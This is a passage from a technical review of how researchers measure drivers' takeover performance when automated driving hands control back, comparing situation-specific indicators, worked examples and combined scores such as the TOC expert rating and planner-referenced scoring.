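*Multidimensional Assessment* also tested how well the driver's state predicts the takeover itself. It distinguished situation awareness from spare capacity, which is the driver's ability to handle a task minus the demands of that task. In a fixed-base simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, 7 seconds before a crash site. The experimenters varied the traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and the difficulty of a memory task. They measured situation awareness and spare capacity with eye tracking and with questionnaires after each takeover, and analysed 466 takeovers.

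They first trained a model to predict each indicator from the driver's age, experience and driving style. They then added the measures of awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the root-mean-square prediction error fell.

| Indicator | Fall in error with awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
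| Takeover time (first conscious input) | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Worry about an accident | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Minimum TTC | none | 3.0% (not significant) |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Peak acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Peak deceleration | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |

Awareness mainly helped predict the quick, almost reflexive responses. Spare capacity was more useful for predicting the driver's first conscious input and how abruptly the driver then steered, accelerated and braked. Neither significantly improved the prediction of minimum TTC.

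The gains were modest. Including spare capacity reduced the typical error in predicting peak deceleration from 3.4 to 2.9 m/s². Some links are also partly circular. Drivers rated their capacity after the takeover, so a driver who had just braked hard may have concluded that the task was too much for them. They rated their worry and satisfaction on the same questionnaire. Among the awareness measures, the best predictor of a quick button press was how alert drivers said they had been before the request, which is different from knowing where the other cars were.

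The two states are also hard to separate in the eye data. The researchers interpreted frequent glances at the rear-view mirror as a sign of high awareness, but frequent checks of the side mirrors as a sign of low spare capacity. Drivers who checked the side mirrors more also steered and braked harder. More difficult traffic could have caused both, so this doesn't show that they should have looked less.

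Other studies disagree about whether awareness improves takeovers. *Multidimensional Assessment* cites two in which more aware drivers were more successful at taking over safely. It also cites an experiment by Agrawal and Peeta in which awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk, the intensity of the response or the car's path, while mental stress made them worse. One possible explanation is that awareness before the request quickly goes out of date. Another is that knowing about a car in the next lane improves the decision but doesn't make the manoeuvre smoother, so peak acceleration would not show the benefit.

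The finding about spare capacity is not settled either. In the 42-driver experiment by Wang and colleagues, higher workload went with slower takeovers but not with worse quality. Their drivers had 10 seconds instead of 7 and rated the workload before the request, not the demands of the takeover. Both results could be right, since a driver may be able to drop a demanding memory task in time and still find the traffic too much to handle.

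### Performance or explanation?

The case for counting the driver's experience as performance rests on comfort and acceptance. Liang and colleagues argue that an unnatural or unpleasant takeover can undermine trust, and that people may then stop using the automation. Considering the driver's experience can also change what a study recommends. They cite one experiment in which older drivers preferred a 45-second time budget to a 15-second one, and another in which researchers seeking safe and efficient takeovers found 10 seconds acceptable. An engineer who looked only at crashes and TTC would have no reason to consider the longer budget.

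The objection is that a driver's feelings don't show how well they took over. A frightened driver who checks the mirror and stops in time has still taken over well. Wang and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the automation more took over more smoothly but also more slowly, and they cite a study in which greater trust went with a shorter minimum TTC. If trust counted as good performance, a system could improve its score by making drivers overconfident.

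Much of the disagreement is about whether the driver or the car is being evaluated. A carmaker choosing between two warnings that lead to equally safe manoeuvres has good reason to prefer the less frightening one, even though fear is not a failing in the driver. Comfort is therefore a legitimate result for the system, as long as researchers report it separately and do not let it offset a near miss. A lower heart rate or skin conductance has no similar value in itself, so these signals should help explain the results rather than count as results. Mirror checks and decisions are part of the driver's performance, and changing lanes without looking is a bad takeover even when the lane is empty.

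Workload is the hardest of these measures to place in a framework. A driver who avoids the wreck with no attention to spare may follow exactly the same trajectory as one who avoids it easily, yet be less able to deal with a car that brakes suddenly a few seconds later. Experimenters could test this by staging a second hazard soon after the first. If drivers who reported a high workload crashed more often at the second hazard, workload would be an early sign of danger that did not show up in the vehicle data from the first manoeuvre.

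## Matching indicators to the situation

Indicators can give conflicting results for even a simple takeover. Suppose two drivers are each travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) when the takeover request comes, and a wreck blocks their lane 233 metres ahead. The time budget is 7 seconds and the next lane is empty.

Driver A starts to steer after 2.5 seconds, keeps the same speed and crosses the lane marking at 4.5 seconds. By then the car has covered 33.3 × 4.5 = 150 metres and the wreck is 83 metres away, so TTC is 83 / 33.3 = 2.5 seconds. The car has taken 2 seconds to get halfway through the 3.5-metre lane change, so the whole change needs about 4 seconds. If the sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, it peaks at 2π × 3.5 / 4², or about 1.4 m/s².

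Driver B starts to brake after 3.0 seconds, at a steady 6 m/s². By then the car has covered 100 metres and is 133 metres from the wreck. Stopping takes 33.3² / (2 × 6) = 93 metres, so the car stops about 41 metres short of the wreck. The lowest TTC is 81.5 / 22.1 = 3.7 seconds, when the car is travelling at 22.1 m/s with 81.5 metres left.

| Indicator | Driver A | Driver B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
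| Takeover time | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | A |
| Peak acceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | A |
| Minimum TTC | 2.5 s | 3.7 s | B |

None of these numbers shows that B is now standing in a live motorway lane. B also has trouble leaving it, because if the car pulls away at 3 m/s² and moves over just before the wreck, it will be doing only about 56 km/h as it joins a lane where traffic is moving at 120 km/h. The following vehicle's TTC would reveal the danger only if there were a following vehicle and the measurement window extended past the 8.6 seconds B needs to stop, counted from the request.

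A stopped car can endanger others even when its own driver is safe. In *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated motorway traffic in which a car automatically brakes to a stop if its driver does not take over in time. They concluded that late or inadequate takeovers can easily cause new conflicts with other traffic. Experimenters could detect B's problem by recording whether a car stopped in a traffic lane and for how long. Whether the stop should count against B depends on the situation, because stopping would have been the right decision if the next lane had been full.

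### A blocked lane, with and without traffic

When the next lane is free, most of the usual indicators are useful. The wreck sets a deadline, so a late first input leaves the driver less time to avoid it, and minimum TTC measures how much time was left. But drivers can either steer past the wreck or stop before it, and these produce very different clearances. Drivers who steer past typically have about a metre, whereas B, who stops, has 41 metres. If nine drivers pass the wreck with 0.96 metres to spare and a tenth stops like B, the group's average clearance is about 5 metres, which is not close to any driver's actual clearance.

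Some researchers exclude drivers whose manoeuvres are not comparable with the rest. *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which a vehicle cut in and braked hard. Zeeb's team excluded ten drivers who changed lanes because their behaviour was not comparable with that of drivers who braked. This makes the averages easier to interpret but discards real takeovers, and drivers often brake and change lanes at the same time. Reporting how many drivers chose each manoeuvre, with separate results for each group, avoids excluding anyone.

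A takeover can score well and still endanger traffic in the next lane. In *Takeover Quality*, Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues had 25 drivers take over at 130 km/h before roadworks that closed their lane, with time budgets of 5, 7 or 20 seconds. In half the takeovers, a car doing 140 km/h was directly behind in the left lane. With a budget of 7 seconds, some drivers changed lanes at once and hardly braked. They had low peak deceleration and a long minimum TTC to the roadworks, but they forced the overtaking car into an emergency stop.

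Doubek and colleagues compared the drivers with a trajectory planner, software that calculates an optimised path through the same scene. The planner braked at about 4 m/s², let the car pass and then changed lanes. Neither the lightest nor the hardest braking was best, so peak deceleration cannot rank drivers here without a reference value. The planner's braking is one possible reference, but it depends on the weights its designers gave to comfort, progress and safety. The planner also had complete information about the scene from the moment of the request, while the drivers needed about 0.9 seconds just to look at the road.

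The most informative indicators in this situation concern the next lane. They include the following vehicle's time to collision (TTC), whether the driver checked the mirror before moving over, and whether the driver was right to wait or go. Takeover time is harder to interpret, because a driver who delays may be looking for a gap.

### Keeping the lane on a curve

When a driver takes over before a bend, there is no obstacle ahead, so TTC cannot be calculated. Xu and colleagues point out that such measures capture only conflicts between vehicles, not those involving a single car. The danger in a bend is leaving the lane, so the natural indicators are the largest lane offset, the time to lane crossing and the number of road departures.

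The 2024 experiment by Du and colleagues shows how much the choice of scene can change a result. They grouped eight scenes by the response required. In four, the driver had to change lanes, for example to pass a stranded vehicle. In the other four, the driver had to stay in lane on a bend, for example after a sensor error or where lane markings were missing. Forty students, all occupied with a memory task on a tablet, took over in a simulator. Half of them faced only lane changes and half only bends, on both an urban road at 56 km/h and a highway at 97 km/h. The takeover request always came 100 metres before the obstacle or bend, so the time budget was 6.4 seconds on the urban road and 3.7 seconds on the highway.

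| Average result | Bend, urban | Bend, highway | Lane change, urban | Lane change, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.87 s | 3.24 s | 2.05 s | 1.78 s |
| Peak resultant acceleration | 3.79 m/s² | 2.70 m/s² | 3.44 m/s² | 6.56 m/s² |
| Standard error of steering angle | 0.56° | 0.11° | 0.33° | 1.03° |
| Skin conductance response | 0.31 µS | 0.21 µS | 0.29 µS | 0.43 µS |
| Minimum TTC | undefined | undefined | 1.63 s | 0.41 s |

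Highway driving looks harsher and more stressful when drivers have to change lanes, but smoother and calmer when they have to follow a bend. An experiment with only one of these scenes would have missed this difference. Du and colleagues attribute the reversal to the higher highway speed, which leaves less time before an obstacle, and to the gentler highway bend, which had a radius of 600 metres instead of 300.

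The curves account for about 0.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration on the urban road and 1.2 m/s² on the highway. The highway drivers had the lower peak even though their road required more lateral acceleration, so the geometry alone does not explain the difference.

Lane position varied slightly more on the highway in both types of scene, but this is hard to interpret because Du and colleagues measured the variation with the standard error. The standard error is normally the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, so it shrinks as the measurement window grows. These drivers could end their windows early by switching the automation back on.

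Bends can also reveal effects that don't appear in other scenes. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Naujoks and colleagues with three scenes: missing lane markings, temporary lines at roadworks and a sharp bend. A higher level of automation made lane position more variable only on the bend.

### Fog and lost lane markings

On a straight road with no lane markings, a driver who does nothing may be safe for several seconds. Du and colleagues left such scenes out of their experiment because failing to take over would have had trivial consequences. Time to collision (TTC) is undefined unless there is a vehicle ahead, and time to the first steering or pedal input is misleading because the driver may have nothing to correct. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Dogan and colleagues in which drivers responded more slowly to missing markings than to an obstacle, but the slower responses don't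 necessarily mean they coped worse.

The standard deviation of lateral position works best in this situation because the driver means to stay in one lane throughout. Glances at the road and hands-on time also help because they show whether the driver was ready to correct a drift before one began.

In fog, drivers also need to choose a safe speed. A driver who can see 50 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only below about 62 km/h. With 100 metres of visibility, the limit is about 96 km/h. Drivers going faster than the limit should slow down, but doing so raises the standard deviation of speed. Speed relative to the distance the driver can see would be a better indicator than the standard deviation.

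The measured effect of poor visibility depends on the indicator and the scene. Du and colleagues cite one study in which drivers in fog came closer to the vehicle ahead, and another in which snow, rain and fog lengthened response times and shortened minimum TTC. But Peng and colleagues found that visibility had no significant effect on how soon drivers pressed the takeover button or on how long they then took to make their first real input. Their drivers were already following another car, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

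### Planned exits

Before a planned exit, designers can choose when the car signals the driver to take over. Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, tested 12 time budgets from 6 to 60 seconds. Thirty people watched recordings of automated driving on their own computers while playing a game on their phones. They pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over and leave the motorway. The video then froze, and they answered questions about the surrounding cars and their own car's speed and turn signal.

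The average takeover time rose from 4.5 seconds with the 6-second budget to 26.8 seconds with the 60-second budget. Drivers with the 60-second budget still had about 33 seconds left when they pressed the key, compared with 1.5 seconds in the shortest condition, so their takeover time would count as six times worse only by the standards of an emergency. Ninety percent of drivers took over before the exit in both conditions.

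The time left before the exit is therefore more useful than the time since the request. Tan and Zhang found that people who habitually left more time were more likely to take the exit successfully, but this is partly true by definition, because they counted an attempt as successful if the person pressed the key before the exit.

Averages also hide differences in drivers' plans. With a minute's notice, the standard deviation of takeover time was 23 seconds, almost as large as the mean. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) identified eight strategies among 32 drivers for dividing attention between the road and other activities. Tan and Zhang's *A Computational Cognitive Model of Driver Response Time* modeled these decisions. The model explained 97 percent of the variation in takeover time for further takeovers by the same people, but 76 percent for takeovers by three new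 people. This is slight evidence, from only ten drivers, but it suggests that takeover time at a planned exit partly measures personal habit.

Pressing a space bar doesn't measure the driving that follows. According to the same paper, a driver who takes over far from the exit must keep up with the traffic and stay in the exit lane or move into it smoothly, while one who takes over at the exit must slow to the ramp's speed limit, possibly on a bend. Speed on entering the ramp is a useful indicator in both cases, but driving slowly half a kilometre before the ramp is a fault.

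A slow takeover matters more if the driver is still thinking about something else. *Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers* (2024) compared drivers by when they disengaged from a non-driving task. Those who disengaged before the request, after an advance warning, performed as well as they did without a task. Those who disengaged between the request and the takeover were slower but drove no worse. Those who had not disengaged by the takeover were slower and also drove worse. Takeover time alone would not show which of the two slower groups drove worse.

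Advance warnings also make it unclear when takeover time starts. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, some takeover requests had three stages: information, warning and command. A driver who takes over at the warning stage has a positive takeover time if timing starts at the information stage and a negative one if it starts at the command. The paper counts faster takeovers as an improvement. That is reasonable for drivers who would otherwise wait until the last moment, but an earlier takeover is not better in itself when there is time to spare.

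### Takeovers that the driver initiates

Ansar and Farooq argue that when no takeover request marks the moment to start timing, researchers must judge the takeover mainly by vehicle movements, such as acceleration and jerk. If the driver intervenes because the system has missed a hazard, researchers can start timing when the hazard becomes visible, but that measures how well the driver was monitoring the road.

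Voluntary takeovers can look better than they should when compared with requested ones, because drivers can wait for an easy moment, such as a straight, empty road. The same factor can also affect different indicators in the two kinds of takeover. In a virtual-reality experiment with 104 participants, Ansar and Farooq found that doing other tasks during automated driving increased mental workload in voluntary takeovers but lengthened reaction times in requested ones. A study that measured only reaction time would have missed the effect on voluntary takeovers.

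### What the time budget does to an indicator

Even in the same scene, an indicator's meaning depends on the time available. The table shows what B's braking at 6 m/s², starting 3 seconds after the request, would have meant at 120 km/h with other time budgets.

| Time budget | Braking needed to stop in time | Result of braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8.3 m/s² | Hits the wreck at more than 60 km/h |
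| 7 s | 4.2 m/s² | Stops 41 m short |
| 15 s | 1.4 m/s² | Stops 307 m short |

The same peak deceleration can be too weak in one situation and an overreaction in another. Fixed limits on takeover time have a similar weakness. Ansar and Farooq classed requested takeovers as unsafe if the reaction took longer than 3.55 seconds, which is their average of 2.63 seconds multiplied by 1.35 to allow for surprise. At 120 km/h, a driver who starts braking after 3.55 seconds needs to decelerate at 4.8 m/s² to stop in time with a 7-second time budget. With 5 seconds, the driver needs 11.5 m/s², which is more than the tyres of most cars can deliver, and with 15 seconds only 1.5 m/s².

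Minimum TTC also depends on the time budget, because TTC starts at that value. In the lane changes studied by Du and colleagues, the highway drivers started with 2.7 seconds less than the urban drivers, and their minimum TTC was 1.2 seconds shorter. The longer the budget, the more minimum TTC reflects drivers' preferences. When Doubek and colleagues allowed 20 seconds, minimum TTC varied greatly between drivers, and the planner changed lanes so late that its minimum TTC was shorter than most of theirs. A low minimum TTC is not a sign of danger when the budget is that long.

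Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcome follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. The outcome is poor when the budget is much shorter than the driver's takeover time. It improves as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, then declines gently because a long wait is inefficient and may annoy drivers or make the request look like a false alarm. The peak may move for drivers who need more time. They present the curve as qualitative, with no measured values, and call for experiments to quantify it.

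The evidence is stronger for the rising side than for the falling side. Gruden and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted fastest when given 3 seconds of warning, but most safely and with the least effort when given 7 seconds.

Whether the curve falls at long time budgets depends on the outcome measured. Liang and colleagues expect safety and control to stay high with long budgets, while efficiency and the driver's experience get worse. Performance measured only by crashes or TTC might therefore improve and then level off without ever falling. In the exit experiment by Tan and Zhang, drivers answered 64 percent of the questions about the traffic correctly with 6 seconds, 84 percent with 16 seconds and 67 percent with 60 seconds, which looks like an inverted U. But after adjustment for trial order and how long before the exit each person took over, awareness levelled off instead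 of falling. Drivers also felt readier to take over and trusted the system more with 60 seconds than with 16, although they thought the 60-second request came too early.

### Should the indicators depend on the situation?

The best argument for choosing indicators by situation is that the same score can be good in one situation and bad in another. Light braking is good on an empty road, but in Doubek's scene it was associated with cutting off another car. Averaging across different scenes does not solve this problem, because opposite effects can cancel out. A fixed list would also include indicators that cannot be calculated in some situations, such as minimum time to collision on an empty bend.

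Using different indicators for different situations makes results harder to compare. A carmaker may want to know whether its drivers cope better with takeovers before bends or before obstacles. If researchers judge the bends by lane offset and the obstacles by time to collision, the results share no common scale. Crashes and road departures apply to every situation, but they are rare. Du and colleagues similarly criticise studies that treat every scene as a separate case, because the findings are hard to reconcile or generalise.

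Freedom to choose indicators also makes false findings more likely. If researchers calculate ten independent indicators and test each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result when there is no real effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Real indicators are correlated, so the figure is somewhat lower. But researchers who pick an indicator after seeing the data can usually find a reason why it suits the situation, so they have to choose it before the experiment.

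Du and colleagues grouped scenes by the response they require, which reduced eight situations to two. They found no significant differences among the four scenes within each group and took this as support for the grouping. With about 20 drivers in each group, however, the test could have missed sizeable differences. The grouping also assumes that drivers will respond as the experimenter expects, but Driver B stopped in a scene that called for a lane change.

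Comparing drivers with a reference path lets researchers use the same scale across situations, but they have to agree on the reference. This method also cannot supply an indicator that is undefined in a given situation. The table lists the indicators that can be used in each situation.

| Situation | Informative | Undefined | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, next lane free | Takeover time, minimum TTC, crashes, stops in a live lane | Overshoot in the new lane, if the driver stops | Average clearance that mixes stopping with steering; lane variability during the lane change |
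| Obstacle, traffic in the next lane | Following vehicle's TTC, mirror checks, correct decision, crashes | Overshoot in the new lane, if the driver stops | Light braking; long TTC to the obstacle alone |
| Lane keeping on a curve | Largest lane offset, time to lane crossing, road departures | TTC and clearance to an obstacle | Lateral acceleration and steering variability that ignore the curve |
| Fog or lost lane markings, straight road | Lane variability, glances at the road, hands-on time; in fog, speed relative to visibility | TTC, unless there is a vehicle ahead | Time to first steering or pedal input; variation in speed |
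| Planned exit | Time left at takeover, speed on entering the ramp, whether the driver made the exit | TTC, unless another vehicle is in the way | Takeover time, if shorter counts as better |
| Driver-initiated takeover | Lane offset, acceleration and jerk, mirror checks | Takeover time and, usually, time budget | Comparison with requested takeovers on harder stretches of road |

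## Combined scores and expert ratings

Even when researchers match their indicators to the situation, a driver can do well on one indicator and poorly on another in the same takeover. Some researchers therefore combine the indicators into one judgement. Xu and colleagues name three well-known ways to avoid relying on a single indicator: the Takeover Controllability rating, the Takeover Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index. Researchers who combine indicators have to decide how much weight to give each one, and that decision can change which driver scores higher.

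### How the weights pick the winner

Driver A steered round the wreck, while driver B stopped in front of it. To combine each driver's minimum TTC and peak acceleration, a researcher first has to put the two measures on a common scale, say from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Suppose a TTC of 0 seconds scores 0 and 4 seconds scores 1, while a peak acceleration of 10 m/s² scores 0 and no acceleration scores 1. A's 2.5 seconds and 1.4 m/s² become 0.625 and 0.86. B's 3.7 seconds and 6.0 m/s² become 0.925 and 0.40.

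| Weight of TTC | Weight of acceleration | Driver A | Driver B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | B |

The ranking changes when the weight of time to collision (TTC) passes about 0.61. Whether the weight should be above or below that value depends on how much harsh braking a researcher would accept in return for a wider margin, so the recordings alone cannot settle it.

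The scaling ranges also act as weights. A researcher who thinks 2 seconds is safe might scale TTC from 0 to 2 seconds. Both drivers then score 1 on TTC, so A gets the higher combined score if acceleration has any weight.

Averaging also lets a good value offset a disastrous one. If a driver never reacts and hits the wreck at full speed, the minimum TTC of 0 scores 0 and the peak acceleration of 0 before impact scores 1, so the average with equal weights is 0.5. Another driver who brakes late at 8 m/s² and stops 4 metres short, with a minimum TTC of 1.0 second, scores only 0.225. Weights of 0.8 for TTC and 0.2 for acceleration barely put the two in the right order (0.24 against 0.20). Researchers can fix this case by scoring any crash as zero, but a driver who scrapes past the wreck with 0.2 seconds to spare would still gain points for steering gently.

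### The take-over controllability rating

Trained people can weigh the measures instead. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) present the take-over controllability (TOC) rating, which they adapted from a scheme for judging drivers, including those impaired by drugs. They doubted that any single threshold could separate safe takeovers from unsafe ones, since the time-to-collision (TTC) thresholds they found in the literature ranged from 1 to 4 seconds.

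Raters work from video of the road, the instrument panel, the driver's hands and feet and, if possible, the face. The clip starts at or just before the takeover request and ends at a point the experimenters have fixed, such as the end of the lane change or the roadworks. Before rating, the raters learn how the car's automation switches off and the ideal way to handle the scene. They check for the worst outcomes first and consider less serious ones only if those did not occur.

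| Rating | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not controllable | Collision, leaving the road, loss of control |
| 7 to 9 | Endangerment | Too small a safety distance to another road user or an obstacle |
| 4 to 6 | Driving error | Braking too late, drifting over a lane marking, changing lanes without a mirror check |
| 2 to 3 | Imprecision | Jerky steering, taking over with one hand, a worried expression |
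| 1 | Perfect | No event |

Within the endangerment band, the rating rises with how far the driver cut into the safety distance and how sharply they had to react. A slight encroachment with little or no reaction is a 7, and one that forces an emergency manoeuvre at the limit of the driver's abilities is a 9. In the lower bands, raters judge the number and severity of the events they saw. A driver with a great many imprecisions may be rated 4 to 6.

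Because of the order of the questions, a crash scores 10 however smoothly the driver steers, which avoids the worst fault of an average. Driver B stopped in the lane although a lane change was possible. The coding sheet lists this as a driving error, so B gets at least a 4. Driver A gets a 1 if nothing else went wrong. If A changed lanes without checking the mirror, that is also an error, even with the lane empty. Raters may treat it as less severe when there is no traffic, but they cannot rate it as an endangerment on the grounds that a car could have been there.

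#### Agreement between raters

The training takes about three hours for a group of up to ten, and Naujoks and colleagues recommend about two more for rating and discussing some ten practice clips. They measure agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Larger differences between two raters count for more in both terms. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Raters should reach a kappa above 0.6 after training.

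Five raters first judged 45 clips on the ten-point scale. Their agreement averaged only 0.44, or 0.50 without one rater who had missed relevant errors. Naujoks and colleagues then regrouped some events and sharpened the definitions. When two of the five raters judged the same clips again, their kappa for the five categories was 0.88. That figure overstates the method's reliability, because both had already rated every clip and choosing among five categories is easier than choosing among ten numbers.

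A better test used three new raters and 66 drivers. The drivers had travelled for 50 minutes in a moving-base simulator before a crash scene blocked their lane with a time budget of 7 seconds. Half had played a quiz and half had done a monotonous task meant to make them sleepy. The experimenters blurred the task in the videos so that it could not influence the raters. Kappa for the five categories was 0.67. In 6 of the 66 takeovers the ratings differed by more than three points, so the raters had not all chosen the same category. The raters discussed those cases, and Naujoks and colleagues then averaged the three scores for each driver.

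#### Ratings and driving data

They compared the average ratings with indicators from the simulator. A positive correlation means that higher indicator values went with worse ratings.

| Indicator | Correlation with the TOC rating | p |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first hand on the wheel | 0.22 | 0.070 |
| Time to first steering input (over 2°) | −0.13 | 0.318 |
| Time to first touch of the brake | 0.27 | 0.026 |
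| Time to first braking (over 10% of pedal travel) | 0.33 | 0.006 |
| Peak speed of the steering wheel | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| Peak longitudinal acceleration | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 0.67 | 0.001 |

Drivers who braked later got worse ratings, but the time of braking accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in ratings. The time of the first steering input has no detectable link to the rating, which is not surprising in a scene where a careful driver may brake first and steer later. One entry lists a correlation of 0.27 among 66 drivers with a p-value of 0.002. It must contain a misprint, because that correlation gives a p-value of about 0.026, and a p-value of 0.002 would need a correlation of about 0.37.

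Naujoks and colleagues take the correlations as a sign of high validity. But the strongest one, with lateral acceleration, mainly shows that raters followed the coding sheet, which required them to mark down violent steering that they could see in the video. Correlations with how close the car came to the wreck would have been more informative about safety.

#### A verdict on the driver and the car together

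The rating covers the driver, the car and the scene together. Raters record an error even if the time budget is so short that everyone must brake violently, or if the automation can be switched off only with a jerk of the wheel that disturbs the car's course. Naujoks and colleagues intend this, since they want to know whether people can cope with a given system in a given situation. An engineer deciding whether a system is fit for sale needs to know this, but when a researcher compares young and old drivers, the rating mixes the car's faults with the drivers'.

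The TOC rating does not depend on any indicator being defined, so it can rate takeovers in a bend, in a patch of fog and at a blocked lane on one scale. It can also be used to judge a group of drivers as a whole. *Rating of Take-Over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving Using an Expert-Rating System* (2019), apparently an analysis of the same 66 drivers, concluded that they took over poorly after either task.

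A group average can mislead. If half the drivers take over perfectly and half crash, the mean is 5.5, which suggests that the drivers made moderate errors. Reporting how many drivers fell into each category avoids this.

The main drawback is the labour involved. Three raters need about 15 hours of training in total before they judge the first takeover, and they may watch each clip several times. Using one rater would take less work but be less reliable. If the kappa of 0.67 is treated as the correlation between two raters, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 3 × 0.67 / (1 + 2 × 0.67), or 0.86.

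### The Take-Over Performance Score

A year later, *Take-Overs in Level 3 Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, Ratter and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Take-Over Performance Score (TOPS), which uses recorded indicators instead of a rater's judgment of each takeover. According to *Quantifying Take-over Quality* (Loosveld, 2019), experts choose the indicators, which fall into three groups: how the driver controlled the car (vehicle guidance), how the driver took in the situation (mental processing), and how the driver rated the takeover. Each group yields one parameter, and researchers can combine the three into a single score.

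Xu and colleagues cite the wrong paper for TOPS. They cite an experiment by Doubek and colleagues, who propose a different method but borrowed their questionnaire from Radlmayr's team. After each takeover, drivers rated on seven-point scales how critical, complex and uncomfortable it had been and whether they had enough time.

Because TOPS includes the driver's own rating, it can rise when the driving has not changed. Radlmayr (2020), in the dissertation *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested a display that showed drivers the system boundary and the reason for the request. Compared with a generic version, drivers rated the takeover as safer and the display as more satisfying, but their takeover performance was the same. If the three parts of a score counted equally, a gain of 0.3 in either the driver's rating or vehicle guidance would add 0.1 to the total, so the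 total would not show which had improved.

Reporting the three parameters separately solves this problem, and TOPS is most useful when reported this way. A carmaker can then see, for instance, that a new display made drivers more comfortable without improving their driving. The total score is a poor basis for any claim about safety.

### Scoring against an optimised drive

Loosveld accepts that the TOC rating and TOPS improve on single indicators, but objects that both neglect how urgent the scenario was, so a low score may reflect the scenario more than the driver. This criticism is only partly right about the TOC rating. Raters know the ideal solution and take the traffic into account, but they deliberately make no allowance for scenarios that leave the driver no good option.

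Loosveld's own method, in a master's thesis written with Porsche, makes that allowance by comparing each driver with an optimised drive through the same scene. The data come from the roadworks experiment that Doubek and colleagues later published, in which 25 drivers and a trajectory planner went through the same six takeovers. The method then works in four steps:

1. Calculate the same indicators for the driver and the planner.
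2. Take the difference between the two for each indicator.
3. Convert each difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means as good as the planner or better.
4. Add up the numbers with weights, separately for safety and for comfort.

The safety score uses the minimum TTC, the smallest distances to the lane boundary and the overtaking car, and how hard that car had to brake. The comfort score uses the peaks and standard deviations of jerk in both directions, and lateral quickness, a measure of how abruptly the car moves sideways. A safety score of 1 means a crash, and a comfort score of 1 means a highly uncomfortable drive.

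For the third step's formula, Loosveld tried straight-line, piecewise and exponential curves, and gave TTC a separate curve for each scene. In a simple straight-line version, if the planner's minimum TTC is 3.0 seconds and the driver's is 2.4, the driver scores (3.0 − 2.4) / 3.0 = 0.2. A driver with 3.5 seconds scores 0, and one who crashes scores 1.

This method identifies the drivers in that experiment who moved over immediately and forced the overtaking car into an emergency stop, because it counts the other car's braking against them in the safety score. Scoring safety and comfort separately also prevents a good comfort score from offsetting a poor safety score.

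Within each score, good values on some indicators can still offset bad values on others. If the four safety indicators counted equally, a driver with perfect values on two and the worst possible values on the other two would score 0.5. A score also misses errors that none of its indicators measure. Driver B, stopped in a live lane with nobody yet behind, would have a perfect safety score if the planner's minimum TTC was no longer than B's 3.7 seconds. TOC raters catch B's error because they can see on the video that the car has stopped where it should not have.

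#### Who sets the standard?

Any score of this kind still depends on arbitrary weights, but they are in the reference rather than in the score itself. The designers of Volkswagen's planner derived its weights from the way people drove by hand. Doubek and colleagues do not claim that the resulting paths are optimal, and they note that a lower weight on acceleration and a higher one on progress would produce a more aggressive drive.

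A reasonable reply is that every driver in a scene is compared with the same reference, so changing it affects them all. Researchers can also run the planner with several sets of weights to see whether their conclusion holds, which is harder to do when the weights exist only in a rater's head.

The planner's complete knowledge of the scene also gave it an advantage over any driver. Doubek's drivers needed about 2 seconds to grasp the wheel and about 2.5 seconds to look at the rear-view mirror. With a time budget of 5 seconds, they were bound to fall short of the planner, and two of them crashed when a car was also overtaking. Researchers who want to judge drivers against what a person could have achieved might start the planner's drive 2 seconds after the request. Starting it immediately measures how much less safe the takeover was than one by a machine that needs no time to look.

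Reference scoring suits comparisons between scenes of unequal difficulty, such as those with 5-second and 7-second time budgets, where raw indicators mostly reflect the budget. It requires a planner that can handle every scene in the study.

### Comparing whole paths

Loosveld compares indicators taken from two drives. Another approach compares the paths themselves. The Fréchet distance, named after the mathematician who introduced it in 1906, measures how far apart two curves are. MathWorld's *Fréchet Distance* explains it with a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other. Each may speed up, slow down or pause, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. If α and β describe how the two walkers pace themselves along the curves f and g, then:

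δ(f, g) = min over α, β of [ max over t of d( f(α(t)), g(β(t)) ) ]

Simulators record points, so analysts use a discrete version of the Fréchet distance that pairs the points of the two paths in order. Suppose the reference car changes lanes over 60 metres. At points 30 metres apart, it is 0, 1.75, 3.5 and 3.5 metres from the centre of the old lane. A driver who starts the lane change 30 metres later is at 0, 0, 1.75 and 3.5 metres. Pairing points at the same distance along the road gives gaps of 0, 1.75, 1.75 and 0 metres. Any other pairing would include at least one gap of 30 metres or more, so the Fréchet distance is the largest gap in this one, 1.75 metres.

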